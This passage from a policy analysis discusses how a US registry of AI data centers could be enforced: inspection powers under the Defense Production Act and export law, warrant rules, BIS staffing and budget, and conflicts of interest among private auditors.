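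The inspection power could also lapse with the Defense Production Act, which was due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A few sections have no expiry date, but the report's 2025 edition does not list the inspection power among them. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that President Trump invoked the act on October 22 to expand petroleum capacity, which suggests that it is still in force. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, by the count of Taxpayers for Common Sense, but let it lapse from October to November 2025. An operator that expected another lapse could delay an inspection until then, so a permanent registry needs its own inspection clause.

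Export law gives BIS a second route. Kurland (2024), then a senior BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that BIS can inspect "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, anywhere in the United States. BIS can also issue subpoenas without going to court first. Advanced accelerators are dual-use, so agents looking for the 84 trays would have a good case for entering the site. It is less clear that they could use the same power for a routine check when nobody suspected an illegal export.

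The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on operators' consent to inspect data centers abroad, and it can refuse validated end-user status to those that won't accept on-site reviews. It doesn't have this leverage over domestic operators.

An operator could also insist on a warrant. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need one if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get it without evidence of a violation by showing a judge that they chose the business under a neutral plan, such as random selection. The law creating a registry should set out this procedure and state that it also covers tenants' locked areas, which the operator may have no right to open.

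### Inspectors and private auditors

BIS has a small staff for the job. At a February 2026 hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that only 11 of its export control officers were checking how buyers abroad used American technology. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, testified there that its "resources are spread thin". Enforcement had $87 million in fiscal year 2025 (Peters 2026), enough to buy about 2,900 H100s at $30,000 each, a small fraction of what one large site holds.

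Congress raised BIS's funding by 23 percent for fiscal year 2026. For 2027, the agency has requested funding for 1,077 positions, including nearly 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad, along with engineers and technical specialists, according to Mondaq. Congress may approve fewer.

A registry would need far fewer people than that. Suppose four inspectors spend three days at each of 200 sites once a year, and every day on site takes two more for preparation and writing up. That comes to 7,200 working days, or about 33 full-time inspectors. Hiring people who understand both networks and accounting would be harder, since AI companies pay them very well. Officials could also visit large sites and those with unexplained differences every year, along with a random sample of the rest.

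Private auditors could do some of the work. The Commerce Department has already approved outside security consultants for some exports of AI chips. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper from a consulting firm, cites the Shaheen III supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university, as a success for this approach. It recommends independent oversight for the largest and riskiest projects and lighter checks for routine ones. Oversight would include inventories by serial number and continuous monitoring, because the firm thinks periodic audits are not enough on their own.

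Alvarez & Marsal has an interest in this recommendation, which it discloses. It is the approved consultant for the KAUST project, and its team, while at another firm, helped design the security system of the Emirati company G42, the paper's other main success story. The paper is therefore better evidence of what such an audit involves than of how well it works. It estimates that a large program starting from nothing would need 12 to 36 months and a single-digit percentage of its total cost. This estimate is more believable, since a firm selling audits has little reason to exaggerate the time and money required. Alvarez & Marsal describes qualified staff as the main constraint, so hiring private firms would not solve the government's recruitment problem.

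The biggest conflict of interest arises when the operator chooses and pays its own auditor, because a firm that reports too many problems may lose the client. Another arises when a firm audits a system it helped build. After the Enron scandal, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to listed companies whose books they audit, and a registry could adopt the same rule. It could also assign auditors to sites at random, pay them from a fee charged to all operators, and have government inspectors repeat a few audits each year without telling the auditors which ones. Alvarez & Marsal calls for accreditation and conflict-of-interest controls but leaves their design to others.
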